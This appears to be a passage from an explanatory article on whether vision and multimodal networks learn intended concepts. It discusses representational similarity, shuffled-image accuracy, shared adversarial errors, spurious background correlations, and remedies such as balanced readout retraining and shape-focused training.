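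These measurements are consistent with networks that broadly match in which things they represent as similar, but not in how similar. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) disputes a further step in the original argument, the inference from similar representations to a single underlying reality. The representations could also be similar because the networks learned from the same internet, with pictures and captions made by people with the same interests.

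### Typical and altered cases

All of these comparisons use ordinary images and text. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can have the same structure on one source of inputs and differ on another. Agreement on typical dogs is therefore poor evidence of agreement on unusual ones.

Burgert and colleagues' figures show how large the difference in behaviour can be. On the original photographs, people were right 97% of the time and the basic ResNet-50 95%. With 36 squares shuffled, people were still right about 74% of the time and the network only 26%. The scores on the originals are close partly because most of those photographs were selected from ones a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. The problem arises the same way in practice, when people judge a network by cases it handles well.

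Networks can agree with one another without having learned the intended concept. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, including some trained on different data, so networks can share errors that people don't make. Networks also differ in less visible ways. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that even changing the random seed leads to measurably different representations.

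### Remedies with measured effects

More varied training has some of the clearest effects. Including renditions among CLIP's training images greatly raised its accuracy on renditions, with almost no loss on photographs. When images were divided into 36 squares and shuffled, the same ResNet-50 architecture kept 28% of its accuracy with basic training and 62% with a modern recipe. The modern recipe differs in several ways, including stronger augmentation and longer training, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

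Breaking the false correlation addresses the cause more directly. If grass agrees with the label 80% of the time instead of 95%, the two-feature model takes about 180 steps instead of 830 to get the beach dogs right. The figure from the description-length calculation also falls, from 350,000 photographs to 140,000. In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tried a version that takes less computation on the birds with swapped backgrounds. They froze the trained network and refitted only its readout, using a small set in which birds and backgrounds were balanced. This greatly improved accuracy on the rare combinations. The network had evidently learned what waterbirds look like, but its original readout gave too much weight to the water.

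Several methods try to make networks rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) adds guidance from language, *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) starts training with line drawings, and *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) imitates how human vision develops. All three report more shape-based decisions, measured at least partly on pictures whose shape and texture conflict. Masking the background can raise the score on such pictures without changing the network, so a higher score alone is weak evidence of a better concept.

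Training on adversarial examples makes networks more resistant to them, but usually less accurate on ordinary photographs. It requires only a definition of which changes are too small to matter, whereas balancing a dataset requires someone to notice the false correlation first. Grass behind dogs is easy to notice, but speckles that a network treats as wrinkles are much harder.
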